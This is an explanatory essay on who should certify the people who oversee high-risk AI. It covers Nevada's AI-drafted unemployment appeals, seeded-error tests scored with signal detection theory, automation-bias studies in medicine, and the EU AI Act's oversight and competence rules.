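# Who Should Certify the People Who Oversee High-Risk AI

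## Overseers, certificates and the three candidate certifiers

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person, called an overseer, to monitor an AI system in use, question it, and override or stop it when it goes wrong. Laws and company policies increasingly rely on oversight for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights (EU law has its own, narrower definition). Oversight only protects people if the overseer is good at the job, so somebody has to check that.

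In March 2026, for example, Nevada's employment agency was about to start using a Google-run AI tool on appeals over unemployment benefits, as The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A person who contests a benefits decision gets a hearing before a state employee called an appeals referee, who until then had written the ruling without AI. Under the new process, the tool checks the hearing record and the documents against Nevada law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. To sign off on the ruling, the referee has to verify the software's findings and the sections of law behind them, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The agency's spokesperson said human review would take another 10 to 30 minutes.

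An outsider, such as a claimant or a state senator, would have trouble knowing whether this referee would catch a serious error. When the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and missed information in the appeal documents, though the agency's director says both problems are fixed. The contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, but that figure doesn't measure how well a referee catches the tool's errors. Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 rulings and 100 of them are wrong. A referee who catches 80 of the bad ones lets 20 through, and a referee who catches 30 lets 70 through, but the signature on the rulings looks the same either way. The 90 percent figure is also only as reliable as the state workers' own ability to spot a mistake, since they decide whether the tool got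 a case right.

Sometimes an outsider has even less information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city where caseworkers use a rule-based program called Avola to help decide who can get welfare benefits. In the city's assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights, the answer to a question about error metrics was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count of the program's errors, nobody can work out what share of them a caseworker catches.

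### What a certificate could and could not cover

An outsider wants to know whether an overseer has oversight competence, which is the demonstrated ability to notice when a particular AI system is wrong or unsafe and to respond correctly in time. The ability has to be demonstrated because a training record is weaker evidence than it looks. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, give the example of a checklist item stating that the overseer "has received adequate training". Ticking that item shows that a course took place, but not that the person would notice a ruling based on the wrong statute.

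Oversight competence is also different from being good at the underlying job. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people can learn to detect AI failures without being experts in the task the AI performs. The reverse problem is probably more common in offices like Nevada's, where a referee with twenty years of hearings behind her may be excellent at weighing testimony and still skim past a plausible but wrong citation, especially after a few hundred drafts that were fine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. State senator Skip Daly described the worry this way: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

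Even a very competent overseer can fail for reasons outside her control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring half of the job into whether the right information reaches the overseer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Noticing and interpreting take competence, though a bad screen makes both harder, but whether the information reaches her depends on whoever designed the system. If the tool overlooks a letter from an employer and the referee's screen shows only the documents the tool used, the referee won't see the letter, however skilled she is at reading drafts.

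An overseer also needs authority to intervene. *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act lists "competence, training and authority" together, but a person can have competence and training without authority. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They deliberately leave out competence, which makes her more likely to understand the situation and use her powers well but doesn't give her those powers. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or interventions that everyone in the workplace ignores by default.

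Working conditions are another separate matter. A Nevada referee would almost certainly catch fewer errors with five minutes for each draft than with 30, though her certificate would be equally true in both cases. Pressure can also come from paperwork. In the Dutch workshops, a legal adviser from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers might be short of time, and that anyone who disagreed with Avola might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The researchers did not observe this happening, but Sterz and colleagues have a similar concern. They think overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they doubt that they could explain the override well.

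So a certificate for the person guarantees neither authority nor decent working conditions. It can't guarantee good intentions either, since someone who wants to abuse the role can also study for the test. Certificates are still worth having, because an incompetent overseer is a bad safeguard even with plenty of time and a working stop button. But somebody also has to vouch for what the certificate doesn't cover, and that may well be a different body from the one that tests the person.

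### Certificates, licences and accreditation

Certification of an overseer is a formal statement, by a body answerable for it, that the person has met a set standard. A licence is a permission that a person or body must have to do the work, and it can be withdrawn. In Nevada, for example, a training firm could start certifying appeals referees, but a referee who failed could still sign rulings. If the state required referees to hold the certificate before signing, and could take it away, the certificate would work as a licence.

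Accreditation is one level up. It is formal recognition that a certifying or auditing body is itself competent and impartial. Somebody would look at the training firm and ask whether its exam can tell a good referee from a bad one, and whether the firm has a reason to pass people who should fail. (One can then ask who checks the accreditor. In practice the chain usually ends at a public authority, with courts or a legislature behind it.)

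It also matters whether a certificate covers the product, the organisation or the person. On a bus service, the vehicle has passed an inspection, the company has permission to operate, and the driver holds a licence. A sound bus can still have a terrible driver, and a company can make a careful driver work for fourteen hours. For AI, certifying the product means vouching that the tool's outputs are right often enough, which is roughly the purpose of Nevada's 90 percent requirement. Certifying the organisation means vouching for how the agency runs things, including whether referees get enough time and whether their overrides stand. Only certifying the person addresses whether a particular referee would catch an error.

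Several of the cases that follow concern products or organisations. An auditor who inspects a factory, for example, vouches for the factory and not for anyone who works in it. These cases are useful for what they show about certifiers, though they don't show how to test an overseer. An examiner who depends on the party under examination faces much the same temptation when certifying a factory as when certifying a person.

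### The three candidates

A regulator is a public authority with legal power over an activity. The clearest argument for having it certify overseers is that it doesn't need the company's business and can bar unfit people from the work. An obvious objection is that it may lack the expertise. It would have to examine people on systems that it did not build and that change with every update, and hire examiners who could earn more at the companies.

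In Nevada, Google is the provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) and the state's employment agency is the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The agency is a public body, but if it certified its own referees, it would be in the same position as a company certifying its own staff. "The regulator" would therefore have to mean some other part of the state.

The second candidate is a licensed auditor, a private outside body that a public authority allows to examine companies. Some US bills propose a version of this for AI companies, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). An auditor can hire specialists at market rates and spread the cost over many clients, and the state can still bar it from the work. However, the company being examined often chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for failing people may lose clients.

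A protected internal team consists of employees who check their own company's safety work, are shielded from dismissal or pressure, and can usually go directly to the board. It has better access than the other two candidates. It can read the override logs, see how overseers behave on an ordinary afternoon with a backlog, and learn about an update before it goes live, while an outside examiner who visits for a day may see everyone on their best behaviour. But the company that pays the team also benefits when its overseers pass. A rule against dismissal does little to protect the team from budget cuts or its members from being denied promotion, and outsiders mostly have to trust the team's account of what it found.

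### Independence and accountability

Much of the disagreement over these candidates is about independence and accountability, which people tend to confuse. A certifier is independent if it is neither controlled by nor dependent on those who gain from a favourable finding. It is accountable if it has to explain its decisions to someone who can impose consequences for them.

A certifier can be independent without being accountable, or the reverse. Suppose a retired judge, with a secure pension and no ties to Google or the agency, offers to test Nevada's referees for free and publishes the names of those who pass. She is about as independent as an examiner can be, but she isn't accountable. If half the people on her list turn out to be incompetent, nobody can make her explain how she marked the test, and she has no post to lose. Now suppose the referees' own manager runs the test. The manager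 isn't independent, having appeals to clear and a wish for everyone to pass, but is accountable, because the agency's director can demand an explanation for every bad pass and fire the manager over it.

Accountability can also create the wrong incentives. If the director asks only why the backlog is growing, the manager will answer for certifying people too slowly but never for certifying them carelessly. Anyone assessing a certifier therefore needs to know what the person it answers to cares about, as well as that it answers to someone.

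### Five questions for every case

None of the candidates has to do the whole job. A regulator could write the exam, a company could run it, and an auditor could check a sample of the results. For that reason, "who certifies?" is too blunt a question to put to a real system, and it helps to break it into smaller ones:

1. Who writes the standard? For AI oversight this is still wide open. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in US public benefits, conclude that it is not yet clear what training overseers should get or what competencies they need. Whoever writes the first standards will therefore have a lot of discretion, including over how many missed errors count as a pass.
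2. Who examines? This need not be the body that wrote the standard. Nevada's statewide AI policy comes from the Governor's Technology Office, which mostly sets standards and stays out of the daily running of agency projects.
3. Who pays? The amount matters less than the route the money takes. A flat levy on every deployer leaves an examiner freer to fail people than a fee from a client who can go elsewhere next year.
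4. Who can withdraw the certificate? Skills fade, and an update can change the way a system fails. A referee who passed on last year's version may never have seen the mistakes that this year's version makes.
5. Who answers when a certified person fails? It could be the overseer, her employer, the provider, the certifier, or some mix of them.

The last question is easy to neglect, because the overseer is the obvious person to blame. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that current laws require an overseer to be present without ensuring that they can oversee, and that the overseer then takes the blame for failures of the whole system. For example, people blame social workers who use predictive algorithms for ignoring the data if they override the AI and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they go along with it and it discriminates. A certificate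 could make this worse, because an employer could cite it as proof that the overseer knew what to do, even if she had five minutes for each case and no real power to overrule the AI. That defence would be harder to use if the certifier and the employer also had to explain themselves after a failure.

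## Testing whether a person can oversee an AI system

Any certifier, whether a regulator, an auditor or a team inside the company, is limited by the quality of its test. Suppose Nevada has an examiner with no ties to Google or the agency certify its referees. Her certificates will still be useless if a referee who catches most bad rulings gets the same mark on her test as one who misses most of them. Her independence removes her reasons to pass referees she knows are bad at the job, but it doesn't help her identify them.

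### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which deals with human oversight. Sample items are that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs" and that a stop button exists. At the other end, overseers monitor an AI system for a set period, and researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when they should, and override correctly.

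Checklists work well for some requirements. An auditor can find out within minutes whether there is a stop button and whether it works. The item about overtrust is much weaker evidence, because a person can know about automation bias and still have it. Langer and colleagues also worry that without a concrete standard, a company can defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

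Empirical testing is expensive because it requires people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction to design and interpret the studies, and a reliable conclusion often needs several studies. The findings also may not transfer to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems sensible for equipment and procedures, but a checklist will nearly always leave doubt about a particular person's competence.

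Even a well-funded examiner has to know the right answer to mark a test. This is easy when a draft ruling cites a repealed statute. It is much harder with fairness. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so two experts might disagree about whether an overseer should have stopped a hiring tool's shortlist. An examiner could test only cases on which a panel of experts agrees, but the certificate would then cover only clear-cut errors.

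### Hits and false alarms

The most direct method for errors with a known answer is a seeded-error test, in which the examiner mixes known AI errors into ordinary cases and counts how many the overseer catches. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) work out how to score this kind of checking using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise. The scoring is part of a commercial test they are developing for people who work with AI assistants.

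Take an invented example. A referee reviews 200 draft rulings, and the examiner has put errors into 20 of them.

| | Referee flags the draft | Referee accepts the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft has a seeded error | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Draft is sound | 18 | 162 | 180 |

Her hit rate is the share of errors she caught, 14 out of 20, or 0.70. Her false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts she wrongly flagged, 18 out of 180, or 0.10. The examiner needs both numbers because a referee who flagged all 200 drafts would have a perfect hit rate without telling flawed drafts from sound ones. For the same reason, Peh and colleagues recommend placing surprising but true statements beside the errors.

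A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 sits exactly in the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For the referee, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8. Someone who flags drafts at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d′ of zero. (A perfect hit rate would make d′ infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half a case to the counts before calculating.)

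The standard needs a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, because a pass mark for d′ alone would not be enough. A second referee who catches 18 of the 20 errors but flags 54 of the sound drafts also has a d′ of 1.8. The two referees are equally good at telling bad drafts from sound ones, but the second flags drafts much more readily. Which of them the state should prefer depends on how it weighs a delayed payment against a wrongful denial, and whoever writes the standard should make that decision.

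Twenty errors is also a small sample, so the 95 percent Wilson interval for this referee's hit rate runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. Suppose the pass mark is 14 out of 20. A referee with a true hit rate of only 0.60 will pass about one time in four and, if allowed three attempts, is more likely than not to pass at least once. A referee with a true hit rate of 0.80 will fail about 9 percent of the time. Someone with a true hit rate of 0.30 would almost never pass, so a short test can screen out very poor overseers, but it can't reliably separate mediocre ones from good ones.

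Estimating a hit rate near 0.80 to within five percentage points requires about 246 seeded errors (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²). If one draft in ten has an error, that means 2,460 drafts. At the 10 to 30 minutes that Nevada's agency expects a review to take, the referee would spend between 410 and 1,230 hours on the exam. Even the 200-draft version would take 33 to 100 hours, so testing a whole workforce would be expensive. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Ten errors planted in drafts about the same hearing would give less information than ten from separate hearings.

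An examiner could save time by putting an error in every second draft, but this would make the test less like the job.

### From the test to the job

An overseer in an exam knows that somebody is watching and that there are errors to find. At work, she may go days without seeing an examiner or an error. Gaube and colleagues point out that people struggle to stay attentive during long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Both problems would make her catch a smaller share of the errors at work than in the test.

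There is reason to expect a gap even for an overseer who never gets tired, because the amount of evidence she should require before flagging a draft depends on how common errors are. Peh and colleagues give a formula for this threshold, which also takes into account how bad each kind of mistake is. If a referee has a d′ of 1.8 and missing an error is nine times as bad as flagging a sound draft, her best policy under the formula catches about 82 percent of the errors when one draft in ten is wrong. When one draft in a hundred is wrong, her best policy catches only about 33 percent, because nearly all of her flags would be false alarms if she kept the same threshold.

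An overseer who has just read fifty sound drafts has good reason to want more evidence before she questions the fifty-first, even if she never calculates the odds. Her ability to tell good drafts from bad ones hasn't changed, but a test with errors in a tenth of the drafts would badly overstate the share of errors she catches at work, where errors are rarer. The overstatement grows as the AI improves. This is a problem because people are most tempted to leave a very reliable system to a single overseer.

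One remedy is to hide seeded errors in her normal work. One a day would give roughly 250 in a working year, about enough for the five-point estimate. If each review takes 10 to 30 minutes, the seeded drafts would make up 2 to 7 percent of those she reviews. She would probably know about the scheme, but that might help keep her alert. However, the examiner would have to intercept every seeded error before it reached a claimant, and would need access to the live queue. An internal team already has that access, while a regulator or auditor would need a law or a contract to get it.

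A certifier should also check that people who score well on a test oversee AI systems well in practice. Peh and colleagues propose checking their own test by comparing scores with supervisors' judgements of real work, but they have not yet done so. Their evidence so far comes from simulations in which AI models stood in for the candidates.

### How often wrong advice misleads people

Bauer (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* to show how little a training record proves. In the study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a ruptured ligament on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order.

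The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2 percent to 96.4 percent. In 833 of the 8,000 readings with AI, it corrected a clinician who had been wrong without it. In 132, a wrong AI diagnosis misled a clinician who had been right without it. Those 132 made up 45.5 percent of the 290 remaining mistakes.

The study's breakdown of outcomes gives a more useful measure of how the AI's errors affected clinicians than the 45.5 percent figure, which is not the chance that a clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of readings. In those cases, clinicians who saw its diagnosis were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent when they worked alone on the same scans. The AI therefore improved their overall accuracy but made them worse at catching its errors. A hospital could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but an examiner who looked only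 at overall accuracy would miss the drop from 77 to 67 percent.

The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand and told them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low. Even so, the misleading cases were concentrated among diagnoses with a stated confidence of 25 percent. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all of them denied that the AI had misled them. An overseer's own opinion of her vigilance therefore shouldn't count for much. Expertise did help. Wrong advice misled the sports medicine specialists an average of 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 times for clinicians from outside the specialty.

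Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The order of the cases is realistic, though, because an overseer will mostly learn to trust a good system in her first weeks with it.

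AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71 percent to 39 percent when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that part of the problem is noticing the cancer, and extra knowledge about cancer may not help someone much if they never look at the right spot.

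*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a relatively mild effect, with wrong AI feedback lowering accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students. An AI system can also make different kinds of errors, such as reporting false findings or missing real ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false aneurysm marked by the AI. A seeded-error test should include both kinds of error, because someone who is good at dismissing false findings may be bad at spotting what the AI missed.

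These studies all used medical images, but Nevada's referees read text. The evidence closest to their work is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined people checking legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can enter against a party who fails to respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

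*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind a company might well send to a human. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted incorrect answers more often than not.

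These results vary so widely that an examiner can't assume a typical hit rate applies to her referees. She has to test them on the system they will use.

### Whether training helps

The natural response to automation bias is to train people, and most laws and policies assume that this works. The evidence is thinner than one would hope. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that these mostly recommend remedies, including education, without pooling evidence on whether the remedies work. (Individual experiments do exist, as the review acknowledges.)

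*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows that a decent course is not enough to ensure that a person can oversee an AI system. The trial's participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

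The harm from reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because three of the six recommendations were sound even in the group with errors, and not every participant read them. Only about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show whether training helped.

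*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a more direct test of warnings, in three experiments where people classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased with help from a biased AI. The disease was fictional, and participants only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In the third, a general warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. The participants were novices doing an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

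Changing the interface may improve oversight more than changing the overseer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher on average than the rest, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

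Certifiers should therefore not award certificates for hours of training. They can leave the choice of course to the employer and test the result. The traffic-light trial complicates this testing, because a doctor who passes with the light on her screen has not shown that she would pass without it.

### When a certificate should lapse

A pass shows that a person could catch one system's errors, as displayed on one screen, at the time of the test. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat an empirical test, and whether an update to the AI or a change of staff should trigger a new one. But Peh and colleagues, whose exam has candidates work with a live AI, hold that changing the model creates a new version of the exam, which the examiner has to check again before using.

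A small change can alter how an AI system fails. In one simulation, adding six facts to the background material for a task did not change what a human had to do, but the model went from making its characteristic mistake nine times in ten to four in ten. A new model, or even a tidier set of documents, could similarly change the mistakes a benefits tool makes. A referee who had learned that the tool confuses two versions of a statute would keep looking for that mistake and might overlook whatever had replaced it.

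The way a screen presents an AI's help can also affect how well people oversee it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct with help from an AI fact-checker. One way of presenting that help raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0 percent, against 61.5 without help). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where the model was right, people who saw its top two answers scored 25.1 percentage points higher than people who got help based on subtasks. Where the model was wrong, there was no significant difference. A referee certified on a screen that lists evidence may therefore not do as well on one that shows a verdict.

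A certificate should therefore name the system, its version, the user interface and the kind of case. Some skills, such as opening the cited statute instead of trusting the summary, surely carry over to other systems, but nobody should assume that enough of them do, so a referee who moves to a different tool should take a new test.

Voiding every certificate at every update would be unworkable, because even a 200-draft test takes at least most of a week. It would be more practical for the certifier to run the new version on a bank of old cases before release and compare its errors with the previous version's. If the new version fails in the same ways and the screen is unchanged, the certificate remains valid. If a new kind of error appears, referees have to pass a short test on that error before they sign any more rulings. The certifier can also reuse some cases from one exam to the next,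 as Peh and colleagues recommend. If a referee does as well as ever on the old cases but badly on the new ones, the cause is probably a change in the system rather than a decline in her ability.

Certificates should also have a fixed expiry date. Gaube and colleagues note that a model's performance can drift over time, even without an announced update. Overseers can also lose skills, as some clinicians appear to after working with AI.

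A rule that requires re-testing after significant updates depends on who decides which updates are significant. The provider is the first to know what has changed, but it has a reason to call most updates minor, because its customers don't want a week of re-testing. The deployer has the same reason, because it would have to pay for the re-testing. For the rule to work, the certifier needs advance notice of every update and enough access to compare the system before and after the update itself.

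## The EU AI Act requires competence but no certificate

The EU AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent, but it lets the organisation that uses the system decide who is competent enough. No outside body has to test overseers before they start work. An authority can ask about overseers afterwards, but it has no official pass mark to judge them by.

As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a system can count as high-risk under the Act because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It can also count as high-risk because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice.

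### What the Act asks of overseers

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to providers. They have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
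- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 mostly regulates the system rather than the overseer, because the provider only has to enable overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A clear screen, accurate instructions and a working stop button could be enough, even if the overseer never reads the instructions.

The second paragraph of *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". But the Act doesn't explain how much competence is necessary. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's list of about 70 definitions with the latest changes marked. The list includes "AI literacy" but not "competence" or "human oversight". The third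 paragraph of Article 26 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own staff and resources.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

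Suppose a stadium uses cameras to spot banned fans, and two people review each match. If each reviewer catches 70 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, a false match that looks convincing to one reviewer will often look convincing to the other. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and 30 percent get through. A second reviewer also doesn't make up for incompetence. Two reviewers who each catch 30 percent would both miss 49 percent, even if their mistakes were unrelated.

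The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it delayed the start of the high-risk rules.

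Deployers of Annex III systems originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to make the start date depend on when standards and other support were available, but the final law has fixed dates.

According to Mayer Brown, a system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore go years without a duty under the Act to assign competent people to oversee it.

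The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and the amended text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a particular result. *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the duty still covers contractors who operate AI for the organisation as well as employees.

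The softer Article 4 does not necessarily soften Article 26. Article 4 is about staff in general, while Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. The natural reading is that a deployer breaks this rule if its overseer is incompetent, even if it paid for training. However, someone has to discover the incompetence before the rule can be enforced.

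### Who checks the product and who checks the people

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's site, sets out who does the assessment. The Omnibus amended this article too. Under the earlier wording, providers of most Annex III systems do the assessment themselves, following the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. They verify that their quality management system complies with the Act and examine their own technical documentation.

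Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied the official standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess products. Providers can choose their notified body, which gives it the same reason to be lenient as an auditor chosen by its client. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead. Notified bodies also check the AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

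A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out. It doesn't examine the customer's staff, and would struggle to, because the assessment takes place before the system goes on sale, when the future overseers may not have been hired. A good assessor might ask whether the provider had tested the screen on typical users, but the answer would still be evidence about the product.

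The remaining candidate is the market surveillance authority, a national regulator that polices products once they are on the market. Deployers must report serious incidents to it and cooperate with its investigations. It could ask about overseers during an investigation, but Articles 14, 26 and 43 do not require it, or anyone else outside the deployer, to examine overseers before the system goes into use.

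### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose a software company finishes a new credit-scoring system in January 2028 and sells it to a bank. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers assessments of creditworthiness. The bank probably couldn't avoid the rules by having a loan officer make the final decision. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines exempt some AI output that only prepares for a human decision, but not a specific recommendation or evaluation.

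The software company assesses its own product, without a notified body. Its instructions to the bank include any oversight measures the bank has to carry out, such as having an officer review every rejection.

The bank then chooses 20 loan officers as overseers and trains them. It also has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Sharma notes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that this duty covers creditworthiness systems even at private companies. In the Act's original wording, the assessment includes a description of the human oversight, and the bank notifies the authority of the results. This notification is the authority's closest contact with the overseers before the system goes live, and a bank can describe its oversight accurately without knowing how many errors the officers would catch.

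Once the system is running, the bank has to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses AI. Under Article 26, a bank counts as having met the monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This provision doesn't cover the separate duty to assign competent people.

Two years later, an inspector, normally from the country's financial supervisor, asks how the bank knows that its loan officers are competent. Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen deployers, reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. He wants them to show a named reviewer with the authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. A bank with all of this would be much easier to inspect, but most of it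 concerns authority and procedure rather than competence.

The logs might not settle the matter either. Say the officers reviewed 10,000 scores and overrode 40 of them, correctly each time. They caught 89 percent of the errors if the system made 45, but only 8 percent if it made 500. The inspector can't tell which is the case without a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong.

### What official guidance accepts as proof

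The most useful official guidance comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). Its non-binding guide to human oversight recommends that deployers evaluate people after training them, and pay special attention to training when a new version of the system arrives. It also proposes a "forced error" mode, a seeded-error test in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs to test how users respond.

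In one of the guide's examples, a system that helps award public aid suggests an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the suggestion as wrong and enter the correct range. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and as a training exercise.

AESIA wants forced errors kept out of live work because they could lead to real mistakes. The worry is reasonable, but the restriction rules out hiding such errors in an overseer's normal work. The forced-error mode is also optional, and the guide sets no pass mark. Its list of suggested documents includes the provider's manual for the mode but not the overseers' scores.

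Other guidance gives even less help with testing people. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to practical verification methods, which it divides into tests, which produce empirical evidence, and controls, which cover procedures, documents and safeguards. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human agency and oversight are controls, including the one for checking whether operators can supervise the system.

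European standards bodies are working on a standard for human oversight. If it becomes a harmonised standard under the Act, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The contents list of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings on testing for automation bias and on training material, but its only heading on the competency of reviewers is in the part about remote biometric identification. DIN, the German standards body, invited comments until 7 October 2026, so the text may change. The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so a bank that simply buys a system may find little in it about examining loan officers.

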